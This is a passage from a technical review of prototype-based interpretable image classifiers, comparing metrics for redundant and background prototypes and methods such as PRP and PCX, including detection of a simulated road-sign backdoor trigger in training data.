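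Suppose a bird has four annotated parts, with two prototypes each on the head and the wing and none on the tail or the legs. The head prototypes have an IoU of 0.8 and the wing prototypes 0.2. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so Coverage is 0.67. For the Gini coefficient, the differences between the counts, over all ordered pairs of parts, add up to 16. Dividing by twice the squared number of parts times the average count gives

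Imbalance = 16 / (2 × 4² × 1) = 0.5

Redundancy = (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5

Diversity = 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5

This calculation averages the overlap over the two parts that have a pair of prototypes. Lin and Wright don't say how to treat parts without a pair. Counting the overlap for the tail and legs as zero would halve Redundancy and raise Diversity to about 0.63.

Very broad activation maps can also inflate these scores. If a class's ten prototypes all activate over the entire bird, each belongs to all 15 parts, so Coverage is a perfect 1. Redundancy is 1 but Imbalance is 0, which makes Diversity 0.5. Ten prototypes that each matched a different part would get only 0.8 for Coverage, because five parts would have no prototype, and 0.83 for Diversity. The ten copies therefore score higher on Coverage, and their Diversity, though lower, is still higher than that of any network Lin and Wright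 tested. A trained network is unlikely to be this extreme, but blurred maps would push its scores in the same direction.

### One attention head for each prototype

Lin and Wright's own network, DAPL ("Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning"), is designed to prevent repeats by comparing each prototype of a class with a different representation of the photograph. After the convolutional network, DAPL applies attention, which recomputes each cell's vector as a weighted average of information from all the cells, with weights that depend on what the cells contain. Ten attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned numbers, producing ten grids of cells instead of one. Each class has ten prototypes, and the network compares the first only with the first head's grid, the second only with the second head's grid, and so on.

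In ProtoPNet, two prototypes of a class can converge on the same vector because both are compared against the same grid. In DAPL they are compared against different grids, but two heads could still learn to represent nearly the same thing. Lin and Wright acknowledge this and add a loss term that rewards a head's own prototypes for activating more strongly than those of other heads. Coverage was 0.523 when this term had a weight of 0.01, peaked at 0.600 with a weight of 0.5, and fell to between 0.434 and 0.579 with weights of 1 or more. Pairing heads with prototypes therefore doesn't explain the results alone, even though Lin and Wright present it as an alternative to explicit penalties.

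The next table gives their results on the birds, with DenseNet-161 as the convolutional network. PixPNet, by Carmichael and colleagues, is a part-prototype network that ties its prototypes more closely to particular pixels. The method in the last row adds a penalty for activation on the background.

| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
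| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| DAPL with background penalty | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |

ProtoPShare, which merges prototypes with similar activation profiles, scores only 0.032 higher on Diversity than ProtoPNet. The table doesn't report variation across training runs, so this difference could be chance. Merging makes the network smaller, but many merges join prototypes of different species, which leaves each species with as many wing prototypes as before. The larger rise in Coverage may come from merging background prototypes, which could well have similar profiles.

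ProtoPNet's score of 0.152 implies heavy overlap. Its Redundancy and Imbalance must add up to about 1.70, and Imbalance, a Gini coefficient, can't exceed 14/15, or 0.93, with 15 parts. Redundancy must therefore be at least 0.76, so prototypes on the same part cover mostly the same pixels. For the best version of DAPL, the sum is about 1.15, which allows any Redundancy between 0.21 and 1. We can't tell from the sum how much of the improvement comes from less overlap and how much from a more even spread over the parts.

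PixPNet has the highest Diversity and by far the lowest Coverage. It can have both because Diversity ignores prototypes that belong to no part, so a prototype on a branch or the sky doesn't lower it. PixPNet's low Coverage may also be partly due to the part threshold. A prototype that responds to a spot on a large wing doesn't count as belonging to the wing if the spot fills less than 20% of it, even though the prototype is on the bird.

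Switching from ProtoPNet to DAPL without the background penalty raised Diversity by 0.125, and adding the penalty raised it by another 0.150. Much of DAPL's final score therefore comes from the penalty rather than the attention heads.

Lin and Wright designed the two scores they use to judge their own network, so the comparison needs some independent support. DAPL's higher accuracy is encouraging but is weak evidence about repetition. The results of their second experiment, on real and manipulated videos of faces, are less clear. In their table, ProtoPNet has a Diversity of 0.312 and DAPL with the background penalty has 0.318, but their text gives the second figure as 0.442. If the table is right, the penalty lowered both of DAPL's scores on the faces, Diversity from 0.378 to 0.318 and Coverage from 0.567 to 0.478. ProtoPNet's Diversity was also twice as high as on the birds, even though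 eight of the ten prototypes in Lin and Wright's example fell on the background. The part threshold was 0.5 for the faces, so the scores on the two datasets aren't strictly comparable.

### Measuring overlap without part labels

Lin and Wright write that no earlier metric directly assesses redundancy, but one from the previous year comes close. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) introduced a Distinctiveness score that needs no part labels. For each test photograph, they draw a fixed-size box around the peak of each prototype of the correct class. They average the IoU over all pairs of boxes and all photographs, and subtract the result from 1.

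In the main comparison, each box is 56 pixels wide, a quarter of the photograph's width. If two prototypes peak 14 pixels apart on the same row, their boxes together span 70 columns of pixels and share 42, so their IoU is 0.6 and their Distinctiveness is 0.4. The overlap score in *OPAL* depends only on whether prototypes peak in the same cell, so it treats neighbouring cells as fully separate. Five prototypes that peak close together in different cells on the same wing could therefore get a perfect overlap score but a poor Distinctiveness score.

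The next table shows results for the birds with five prototypes per class. All the networks use DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels. TesNet and EvalProtoPNet (the network from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*) push prototypes towards being perpendicular. Consistency again measures how reliably a prototype matches the same annotated body part.

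| Network | Accuracy | Distinctiveness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88.16% | 11.99% | 1.30% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 88.14% | 10.34% | 2.83% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 90.06% | 72.12% | 67.80% |
| TesNet | 90.35% | 81.93% | 58.60% |
| ProtoPool | 89.90% | 89.62% | 29.27% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 90.82% | 94.45% | 66.40% |

ProtoPNet's score barely changed with box size, from 12.35% with 36-pixel boxes to 11.30% with 90-pixel boxes, while TesNet's fell from 85.48% to 71.18%. Enlarging the boxes increases the overlap between those around nearby peaks, but boxes around the same peak overlap completely at any size. ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore seem mostly to share exactly the same peak. If even one of the five prototypes peaked well away from the others, four of the ten pairs would not overlap, and the photograph would score at least 40%. With an average of 12%, this can happen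 in at most 30% of the photographs.

This may be an extreme case. Zhu and colleagues observe that ProtoPNet's maps scatter over the background when it uses DINOv2. In Lin and Wright's convolutional version, the goldfinch prototypes were at least split between background and wing.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the orthogonality penalties in TesNet and EvalProtoPNet may explain their better scores. But Deformable ProtoPNet also penalises prototypes that aren't perpendicular, and it has the lowest score in the table, so the penalty alone can't be enough. It is also hard to explain why, with three prototypes per class instead of five, TesNet's Distinctiveness was only 41.24% and EvalProtoPNet's was 25.67%, since fewer prototypes should be easier to keep apart.

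Zhu and colleagues propose grouping the patches of the training photographs and using the average of each group as a prototype, rather than adjusting prototypes to improve classification. Their method first discards background patches, then assigns every remaining patch of a class to one of the class's prototypes so that each prototype receives about the same number. This constraint prevents all the prototypes from gathering on one small part, but it could also divide a large wing between two prototypes. The two would count as distinct even if a person saw the same feathers in both.

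Next, the method fixes the prototypes and adapts the network to the birds. Before this step, Distinctiveness was 96.07% and accuracy was 77.96%. Training for classification alone raised accuracy to 90.78% but lowered Distinctiveness to 80.41%. Adding a loss term that keeps each patch close to its own prototype and far from the class's other prototypes gave 96.74% Distinctiveness and 91.02% accuracy. These last two figures differ slightly from those in the main comparison. Because the prototypes didn't move in these runs, the drop in Distinctiveness must come from changes in the feature vectors. This fits the earlier argument that cross-entropy favours repeated evidence.

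Zhu and colleagues point out that prototypes scattered over the background can easily achieve a high Distinctiveness, so they add a Comprehensiveness score. To compute it, they threshold all the activation maps of the correct class, join the regions, and take the IoU between the joined region and the outline of the bird. Their network scored 73.57% with a threshold of 0.6, 61.88% with 0.7, and 32.06% with 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, TesNet scored 43.21% and ProtoPNet 7.45%. The scores change with the threshold, but the ranking was the same for all three, so the score is more useful for comparing networks than for judging one alone.

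### Overlap among the prototypes a user sees

Distinctiveness compares only prototypes of the correct class. Schlinge and colleagues instead compare the five prototypes that activate most strongly on each photograph, because a typical explanation shows only a few prototypes. On a photograph of a sparrow, these five could come from several sparrow species and all match the head. A comparison within one class would miss this repetition.

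They measure contrast in location by the distance between two peaks, in horizontal plus vertical steps on the grid, and by 1 minus the IoU of the two rescaled maps, with a threshold of 0.5. These are among 22 measures, 13 of them new, that they apply to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. *ProtoMask* (2025), which presents another prototype network, uses some measures from the same software library, but compares prototypes with each other only by cosine distance.

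PIP-Net, by Nauta and colleagues, uses each channel of the convolutional network's output as the activation map of one prototype, with no prototype vectors. A softmax is applied across the maps at each cell, so raising one activation lowers the others. Schlinge and colleagues found near-perfect contrast in location for PIP-Net and weak contrast for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net was also more accurate on the birds, at 74.00% versus 70.18%. On an average bird photograph, about 68 of PIP-Net's prototypes had at least a tenth of the strongest activation, compared with about 1,348 of ProtoPNet's.

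The competition between maps makes low overlap likely by design, so the near-perfect contrast doesn't show that each prototype represents one part. Consistency was low for all three networks and only slightly better for PIP-Net. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that a prototype may represent a coherent concept in one photograph but typically corresponds to several over the whole test set. Two prototypes can therefore repeat each other without ever overlapping. For example, one might match the head in some photographs and the wing in others, while the second does the reverse, so both represent the same two concepts.

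Forcing prototypes apart can also leave some of them with nothing useful to match. *OPAL* makes its prototypes compete in a similar way. They mostly matched meaningful parts with up to five per class, but with ten, a few matched regions of little relevance, including background, perhaps because a class may not have ten distinctive regions.

Measures that depend on identifying the part a prototype matches are harder to apply to new data because they need part labels. Of the five main datasets in *OPAL*, only the birds have them. Schlinge and colleagues measured consistency and overlap with the object only on the birds because their other three datasets lacked the necessary masks and part labels. Computing Coverage for chest X-rays would require someone to mark the anatomy first. Distinctiveness and contrast in location don't need part labels, and Comprehensiveness needs only an outline of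 the object.

### Two concepts in one region

Measures of overlap cannot separate two concepts that share a region. If one prototype responds to the brown colour of a wren's wing and another to its barred texture, an automatic search would flag them as repeats. Some networks separate such properties on purpose. LucidPPN, by Pach and colleagues, aims to distinguish colour from shape, so two of its prototypes may fall on the same part by design.

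Overlap can also miss a true repeat, such as when one prototype matches a bird's left foot and another matches its right foot. Part labels help here only if the annotators used one label for both feet. Labels can also be too coarse for comparing prototypes across species, because a red wing and a blue wing both count as "wing".

Comparing activation profiles as well as overlap removes some of these errors. The wren's colour and texture prototypes share a region, but their profiles differ if the dataset includes plain brown wings or barred grey ones. If it includes neither, the prototypes will match in both respects even though they represent different concepts. A pair that matches in both respects is still a better candidate for merging than a pair that matches in only one.

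## Finding prototypes that respond to backgrounds and artefacts

A prototype of sky or a watermark might not duplicate any other prototype, so comparing prototypes with each other won't find it. An automatic search needs other information, such as the classes of the images the prototype matches or the object's outline.

### Checking which classes a prototype matches

ProtoPNet's pruning rule uses class labels. For each prototype, it finds the training patches with the nearest feature vectors, counts how many come from the prototype's class, and deletes the prototype if the count is below a threshold. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule with six patches and a threshold of three. One of the six is normally the prototype's source patch, because projection made the two vectors identical, so two more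 from the same class are enough to keep the prototype.

These made-up cases show what the rule does:

| Prototype | Patches from its own class, out of 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sky that appears behind many species | 1 | deleted |
| Wing bar that several sparrows share | 2 | deleted |
| Head with unusual markings | 6 | kept |
| Watermark that appears in one class only | 6 | kept |

Sky looks much the same behind any bird, so the patches nearest to a sky prototype come from many classes. The patches nearest to a watermark prototype are other copies of the watermark. If they all come from one class, the prototype should pass as easily as one for a distinctive head, because the rule keeps concepts that go with a single class, as spurious concepts do in the training data. The watermark doesn't have to be common, since six photographs containing it are enough for a perfect count.

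The rule can also make the opposite error and delete an important prototype, as the wing bar example shows. Rymarczyk and colleagues examined the prototypes that the rule deletes and concluded that around 30% represented significant parts of the object rather than background. They point out that the rule can delete such prototypes just because they resemble something in another class.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird, before and after applying the rule. The rule deleted 666 prototypes, about a third if the network had the usual 2,000. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, then recovered to 78.0% when they refitted the last layer. A drop of almost four points is surprising if most of the deleted prototypes showed background that doesn't help identify any species. A sky prototype may add a similar amount to its class's score on most photographs, and training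 would have balanced the classes with those amounts included. Deleting six prototypes from one species and none from another would then lower the first species' scores relative to the second's until the weights were adjusted.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version with an extra loss term that makes prototypes of similar classes resemble each other. The rule deleted only 409 prototypes from this network, compared with 666 from the ordinary one, although we might expect more deletions because the prototypes' nearest patches could easily come from the wrong species. They take this as a sign that fewer of these prototypes fall on the background. However, the deletions lowered accuracy by 5.0 points before refitting, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary network, so the average loss per deletion was about twice as large. More of the deleted prototypes may therefore have been useful parts.

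### Measuring activation outside the object

An outline of the object allows a more direct check. Lin and Wright use a mask that marks each cell of the grid as object or background, and define

background bias = activation in background cells / activation in all cells

The head prototype H from the first worked example had activations of 4.61, 1.10, 1.07 and 1.11 in the four cells. If the bird fills the two cells on the left, the background bias of H is (1.10 + 1.11) / 7.89, or 0.28, even though its activation peaks on the bird's head.

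The bias is this high because the score uses the whole activation map, while the network uses only the peak. On a 7 by 7 grid, the weak activations together can outweigh the peak. Suppose a prototype has an activation of 4.61 in one cell and 1.10 in each of the other 48, and the bird fills 20 cells. The bias is 0.56 if the peak is on the bird's head and 0.62 if it is in the sky. These scores are close, even though the prototype matches the bird only in the first case. They would differ more in a network whose activations are weaker away from the peak.

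Lin and Wright turn the score into a foreground loss, which they add to the training loss of their network, DAPL. For each training image and each prototype, the penalty is

penalty = max(0, background bias − tolerance)

and the foreground loss is the average of these penalties. With a tolerance of 0.25, a bias of 0.28 costs 0.03 and a bias of 0.20 costs nothing. Training can lower this loss by moving a prototype's peak onto the bird, but also by reducing weak activations in the background while the peak stays where it is. A lower bias therefore doesn't guarantee that the prototype now represents something different.

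They also restrict projection so that a prototype's picture can come only from a patch that is more than half foreground. After projection, they delete prototypes according to their average bias. They give the criterion as a bias below 0.3, but presumably mean above 0.3, since a high bias means background.

The bird dataset comes with masks, but Lin and Wright had to make their own for videos of faces. They located 468 points on each face, drew an outline around them and refined it with a segmentation model. The network by Zhu and colleagues avoids this work by estimating which patches belong to the foreground in its first stage of training.

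DAPL was most accurate, at 82.02%, when its foreground loss tolerated a moderate amount of background activation. With the strictest tolerance, 0.01, accuracy was 80.79%, lower than the 81.57% it reached without any foreground loss. Coverage, which measures how well the prototypes match the bird's labelled parts, was also lower with the strictest tolerance, at 0.552 instead of 0.584. Lin and Wright don't report how much these results vary between training runs, but accuracy rose steadily as they raised the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.25, so chance seems an unlikely explanation.

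Their explanation, that the object's edge carries information, is plausible because the grid is so coarse. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a cell on the outline contains both feathers and sky but has to count as one or the other. A strict limit would then penalise prototypes for matching the shape of a wing. The network may also benefit from real context, such as the sea behind a seabird. Enlarging the mask by one cell in every direction would help separate these explanations, because a strict limit should then stop lowering accuracy if only the outline matters.

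So activation on the background isn't sufficient evidence that a prototype is spurious. Nor can we tell from test accuracy, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. If a species usually appears in front of the same reeds in both, a prototype of reeds will raise accuracy whether or not we want the network to rely on it. A high background bias is therefore a good reason to flag a prototype for a reviewer, but not to delete it automatically. A prototype with a low bias may still be spurious, since an artefact on the object itself, such as a sticker on a road sign, lies inside the mask.

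### What an enlarged activation map hides

A reviewer who inspects a flagged prototype needs to see what it responds to, and ProtoPNet's pictures are often too coarse to show this. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs in which about 15 to 20% of the horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark. One shows a horse galloping on grass, with the watermark in the lower left corner. When Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the collection, one of its ten horse prototypes activated strongly in that corner. The corner contains both grass and text, and the activation map doesn't show which of them the prototype responded to.

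ProtoPNet enlarges the map by interpolation, which fills in the pixels between the map's few cells with intermediate values. Interpolation uses no information about the network or the photograph, so the enlarged map is smoother but no more precise.

The enlarged map can also highlight the wrong place. It matches each cell to the patch directly beneath it, but the network computes the cell's feature vector from a much larger area. A prototype could peak in a cell over the grass because of text some distance away. Gautam and colleagues observed something like this in a network they had trained on road signs with an added yellow square. The enlarged maps often highlighted areas next to the square rather than the square.

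### Tracing an activation back to pixels

Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) starts with a prototype's activation on an image and distributes it backwards through the network to the pixels. It builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), an earlier method that does the same with a class score. Both methods give each unit in the network a score and divide that score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a score of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2.

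PRP works in three steps:

1. It gives the prototype's whole activation to the cell where the prototype peaks, and nothing to the other cells.
2. It divides this amount among the numbers in the cell's feature vector. Each number's share is proportional to 1 / (d² + ε), where d is the difference between that number and the corresponding number in the prototype. The numbers that match best therefore receive the most.
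3. It passes these amounts back through the convolutional layers, counting only positive contributions, until they reach the pixels.

The result is a map with one score for each pixel. PRP distributes the prototype's activation before the network multiplies it by the class weight, so the map shows why the prototype matched, even if the match hardly affected the label. Despite its name, PRP therefore doesn't measure concept relevance in the sense of how much a prototype contributed to the prediction.

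The second step has a weakness, because PRP gives credit for a close match even if that match would occur almost anywhere. In the first worked example, prototype H was (0.8, 0.2) and its best cell was (0.9, 0.2), with an activation of 4.61. The first numbers differ by 0.1 and the second numbers are equal, so with ε at 0.0001, the second number receives about 4.56 and the first only 0.05. But the bottom right cell, (0.1, 0.2), matches the second number equally well, and H barely activates there. The first number distinguishes the two cells, yet it receives almost none of the score. Real feature vectors are longer (128 numbers in these experiments), which spreads the score more widely, but the closest matches still receive the largest shares.

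Gautam and colleagues therefore tested whether the maps identify the pixels that matter. They began with a random image and gradually copied in pixels from a photograph of a stop sign, starting with those scored highest in the PRP map. They did the same with ProtoPNet's enlarged maps and compared how quickly the prototype's activation rose. Averaged over 50 photographs and all the stop-sign prototypes, the activation rose faster with the PRP order, both with and without the yellow square. The class score also rose faster. Two of the ten prototypes activated strongly even on random noise, so they hadn't learned anything specific.

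For the galloping horse, the PRP map gives high scores to parts of the text. For another photograph, Gautam and colleagues show maps for the four most active horse prototypes. One highlights features of the horse, one the rider, one the grass and one the watermark. Reading the maps still takes judgement. Gautam and colleagues count the rider among the effective features for recognising a horse, but a horse need not have a rider, so the rider prototype is arguably spurious too.

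### Separating the images that contain an artefact

Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Gautam and colleagues also propose an automatic way to find the affected training images. They compute one PRP map per prototype for every image of a class and treat each image's maps as different views of that image. A clustering algorithm then uses all the views to divide the images into two groups. If the artefact changes the maps enough, one group will contain the images with the artefact and the other the rest.

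They compare this with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), an earlier method that uses one map per image. SpRAy computes each image's LRP map for the class score, shrinks the maps and applies spectral clustering, which links images with similar maps and splits the resulting network where the links are weakest.

The multi-view algorithms combine the maps in different ways. Co-Reg applies spectral clustering to each prototype's maps and adjusts the results so that the groupings agree. SiMVC uses a small neural network to turn each map into a short vector, takes a weighted average of each image's vectors and clusters the averages. MCGC builds a single set of links between images that fits each prototype's maps as well as possible.

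The tests used LISA, a dataset of road signs filmed from a car, with its 47 types of sign merged into five classes. Gautam and colleagues made three versions of the training data. In two of them, they added a yellow square like a sticky note to the bottom of 50% or 20% of the stop signs. In the third, they added it to 15% of the stop signs and changed the labels of those images to "speed limit". This imitates a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a chosen mark triggers a wrong answer.

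The next table gives the clustering accuracy, then the F1 score for the group with the square. F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as Coverage, so it is low if a method misses most of the affected images or mixes them with many clean ones.

| Method | Square on 50% | Square on 20% | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy, one LRP map per image | 64.66%, 0.45 | 72.91%, 0.04 | 97.61%, 0.91 |
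| SpRAy, ten PRP maps joined together | 53.59%, 0.68 | 76.29%, 0.08 | 80.23%, 0.02 |
| Co-Reg | 99.57%, 0.99 | 94.54%, 0.86 | 99.42%, 0.98 |
| SiMVC | 99.43%, 0.99 | 97.99%, 0.95 | 79.44%, 0.60 |
| MCGC | 67.53%, 0.72 | 80.03%, 0.61 | 91.60%, 0.76 |

When 20% of the images contain the square, labelling every image clean would be 80% accurate. Both versions of SpRAy did worse, and their F1 scores were close to zero. Co-Reg found the square reliably in all three cases. Another multi-view algorithm, WMSC, did about equally well.

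Most of the improvement must come from how an algorithm combines the views rather than from using ten maps instead of one, because SpRAy in the second row had the same ten PRP maps as the multi-view algorithms and still failed. Joining the maps into one long list probably lets differences in the other maps outweigh the few that show the square clearly. The choice of algorithm also matters, since MCGC used the views separately but had mediocre results.

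SpRAy did well on the backdoor. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the negative scores in its LRP maps, which record evidence against the predicted class. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" contains much more of this evidence than a real speed limit sign. PRP counts only positive contributions, so it discards this evidence.

These results don't show how the method would perform on a class that nobody suspects. Gautam and colleagues always asked for two groups, and every class they tested contained the artefact. In a class without an artefact, the algorithm would still return two groups, perhaps signs in sun and signs in shade, and a reviewer would have to inspect both to decide whether the difference matters. Tests are harder when the reviewer doesn't know the artefact in advance. The method also can't help when every image of a class contains the artefact, because there is no clean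 group.

Gautam and colleagues propose removing the affected images after the clustering, then retraining the network. This seems sensible, since the groups were nearly perfect in the best cases, but the paper's tables don't include a network retrained on the cleaned data.

### When most prototypes contain the artefact

It would be simpler to delete only the prototype that represents the artefact. Gautam and colleagues tried this on the road signs, using ProtoPNet's enlarged maps to choose which prototypes to delete and then refitting the last layer. Besides the versions above, they trained a network on images with the square on every stop sign. The table shows the percentage of stop signs that each network classified correctly.

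| Training data | Test signs | Before | After deletion | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on 100% of stop signs | with square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Square on 50% of stop signs | with square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Backdoor | with square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| | without square | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

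The first network had learned little about stop signs except the square, and deleting two prototypes didn't remove its reliance on it. The deletion lowered accuracy on signs with the square by 78 points, but refitting the weights of the remaining prototypes restored most of the lost accuracy, while accuracy on signs without the square stayed at 38.2%. The remaining prototypes must therefore have contained information about the square, even though their enlarged maps didn't show it.

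Deletion raised accuracy on clean stop signs from 6.5% to 38.2%, which is hard to explain. Activations are never negative, so deleting a prototype can help a class only if the prototype had a larger weight for a rival class. Gautam and colleagues don't discuss this.

The second network is weaker evidence because it recognised 94.6% of clean stop signs, so it had also learned features of the sign itself. It could recognise a stop sign with the square from the sign's letters and corners, even if no trace of the square remained in the prototypes. Its perfect accuracy after deletion therefore doesn't show that it was still using the square.

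The backdoor gives the clearest result. Nine of the ten speed limit prototypes appeared to show real speed limit signs, and only one appeared to show the square. Without that one, the network still misclassified 93.5% of the stop signs with the square, and 97.5% after refitting. According to the PRP maps, nearly all the speed limit prototypes responded to the square. A reviewer who looked only at the source patches would have approved nine prototypes that could still trigger the wrong label.

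Prototypes can share an artefact in this way because each prototype is a list of numbers rather than a single concept. If one number reflects the presence of a yellow square, any prototype can have a high value for it as well as values that describe letters or corners. When the square is the strongest evidence for a class, cross-entropy also rewards prototypes that include it, for the same reason that it rewards repeated prototypes.

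It is less clear how often this happens outside these experiments. The deletion tests all used one type of convolutional network, one dataset and one artificial mark. The square was on the sign, close to the letters and corners that other prototypes matched, so their cells could easily include part of it. The horse watermark was a natural artefact in the corner of the photograph. Gautam and colleagues show four prototypes for the horse class, and only one responds to the watermark's text. They didn't run a deletion test on the horses, so we don't know whether removing that prototype would have been enough.

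The PRP maps may also exaggerate how widely an artefact has spread. They leave out negative contributions, and a bright square with sharp edges probably produces strong positive ones in the early layers whichever prototype PRP is tracing. However, the accuracies after deletion don't depend on PRP, and they support the same conclusion for the first network and the backdoor.

The refitting may be part of the problem. It probably used the original training images, in which the square still predicted the label, so the new weights would favour any remaining trace of the square. Refitting on images without the square might have given a better result, though it could not have removed the square from the feature vectors. Methods such as ProtoPDebug, which uses a reviewer's feedback to train the network further, can change the features and the prototypes as well as the weights.

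## Comparing concepts inside ordinary networks

Most image classifiers have no prototype layer, so they have no prototype vectors or source patches to compare. But they have thousands of internal units, each of which may respond to a visual property, such as feathers or a watermark. In a convolutional network, a unit is usually one channel of a layer, which produces one activation map. If we treat each unit as a concept, we can compare predictions by the concepts they rely on, or compare the units with each other.

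### Prototypes of whole predictions

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which works on any trained network. Each PCX prototype represents a whole way of reaching a prediction, which they call a prediction strategy. The masts and water prototypes for "ship" mentioned earlier are examples.

For each training image of a class, PCX uses LRP to distribute the class score back to a chosen layer. It adds up the amounts that reach each unit to get that unit's concept relevance, then divides the relevances by the sum of their absolute values to express them as shares. These form a vector ν with one entry per unit. A watermark contributes to the same entry wherever it appears in the image, whereas its position affects the pixel maps that SpRAy compares.

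PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of the class. This describes them as several overlapping clouds, each densest at its centre:

p(ν) = λ₁ N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + ... + λₘ N(ν; μₘ, Σₘ)

Here N is the Gaussian density. Cloud i has a centre μᵢ, a weight λᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ, which describes how much each relevance varies and which relevances vary together. The weights add up to 1, and the user chooses the number of clouds, m. Each cloud is a prototype. Its centre may not match any real image, so PCX shows the training image closest to it.

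For a new prediction, PCX computes the log-likelihood and the difference from the most likely prototype:

L(ν) = log p(ν)

Δ = ν − μᵢ

A low L marks the prediction as an outlier. Positive entries in Δ show which concepts the network used more than usual, and negative entries show which it used less.

In the made-up case below, we follow only three concepts for the flamingo class. The two prototypes have equal weight, and each relevance varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05.

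| | Feathers | Red colour | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1, flamingo standing in water | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prototype 2, close-up of a flamingo | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| New prediction | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Difference from prototype 1 | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Difference from prototype 2 | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.25 |

The differences from prototype 1 are 0, −2 and 1 standard deviations, and their squares add up to 5. For prototype 2, the squares add up to 45. If D is this sum, each cloud has a density of 508 × e^(−D/2), which is about 42 for prototype 1 and practically zero for prototype 2. Half of 42 is 21, so L is log 21, or about 3.0. A prediction at the centre of prototype 1 would get 5.5. About 17% of the predictions in that cloud would deviate at least as much as the new one, so it is only mildly unusual. It differs, according to the difference vector, because the network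 relied less than usual on red colour and more on water.

The covariance matrix can change this conclusion. If red colour and water usually vary in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5, the combination is less surprising and D falls to 4. With a correlation of +0.5, D rises to 9.3. However, a covariance matrix for 512 units has 131,328 separate numbers to estimate, and most classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, have about 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few images.

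### Similar classes and the features that separate them

When each class has one prototype, the cosine similarity between the prototypes' centres shows which classes the network recognises in similar ways. Dreyer and colleagues computed this similarity for every pair of the first 20 ImageNet classes, using the convolutional network VGG-16. In the resulting matrix, the fish formed one cluster and the birds another.

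The prototypes for the brambling and the robin, both small birds, had a similarity of 80%. The network relied on orange-brown colour for both, but a grey-white spotted texture counted towards the brambling, and a combination of brown, white and black patches counted towards the robin. The prototypes are therefore not redundant, despite their similarity. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.8 are still 0.63 apart, which is enough for them to differ in the features that separate the species.

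The matrix also can't show whether the shared concepts are sound. In another comparison, the goldfish and house finch prototypes shared a "scales" texture, but only the finch prototype included a concept that Dreyer and colleagues call "animal on branch", which covers the bird's surroundings as well as the bird. Two birds could have similar prototypes because of their plumage or because people photograph both on branches, and a reviewer would have to look at the individual concepts to tell which.

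Within a class, two prototypes with nearly the same centre would represent the same strategy. PCX has no rule for merging them, so the amount of repetition depends on how many prototypes the user asks for. With eight prototypes for "hen", some represented brown hens, some white and some black. These distinctions are useful for sorting photographs by colour, but may be needless detail for someone who only wants to know whether the network relies on the hen. The prototypes also became less stable as their number increased, changing more when Dreyer and colleagues fitted them to different subsets of the images.

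Units can also be redundant. If three units all respond to water, they divide its relevance among them, and each may look unimportant in the difference vector even when water contributed a lot overall. PCX can work with combinations of units instead of single units, but Dreyer and colleagues say it is still an open question how to choose the combinations that people can best interpret.

### Relevances against activations

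The same procedure can use activations instead of relevances. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two by testing outlier detection on seven animal families, such as snakes and terriers. For each family, they fitted prototypes to eight classes and checked whether images from five other classes in the family got lower likelihoods. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a random outlier gets a lower likelihood than a random ordinary image. Guessing would give 50%.

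| What the vector contains | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevances | 70.9% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Largest activation of each unit | 54.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% |
| Mean activation of each unit | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |

The standard errors are at most 0.5 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Activations record everything the network detects, including concepts that hardly affect the label, and relevances filter most of these out. Some of the advantage may simply come from the class LRP starts from. If that is the predicted class, the relevances already reflect the network's decision, so two images with different predicted labels would get different vectors even if their activations were alike.

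The covariance information also helped. When Dreyer and colleagues kept the same centres but replaced the likelihood with the plain distance to the nearest centre, the scores for relevances fell to 69.0%, 77.0% and 77.7%. On stability, relevances scored 91.7%, 90.6% and 96.1%, lower than the largest activations, which scored above 99% for all three networks.

The test suggests a weakness in comparing prototypes by their activation profiles, as ProtoPShare does. Two concepts can be present in the same images while only one of them affects the label. However, the test didn't measure redundancy.

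### The watermark and the cats

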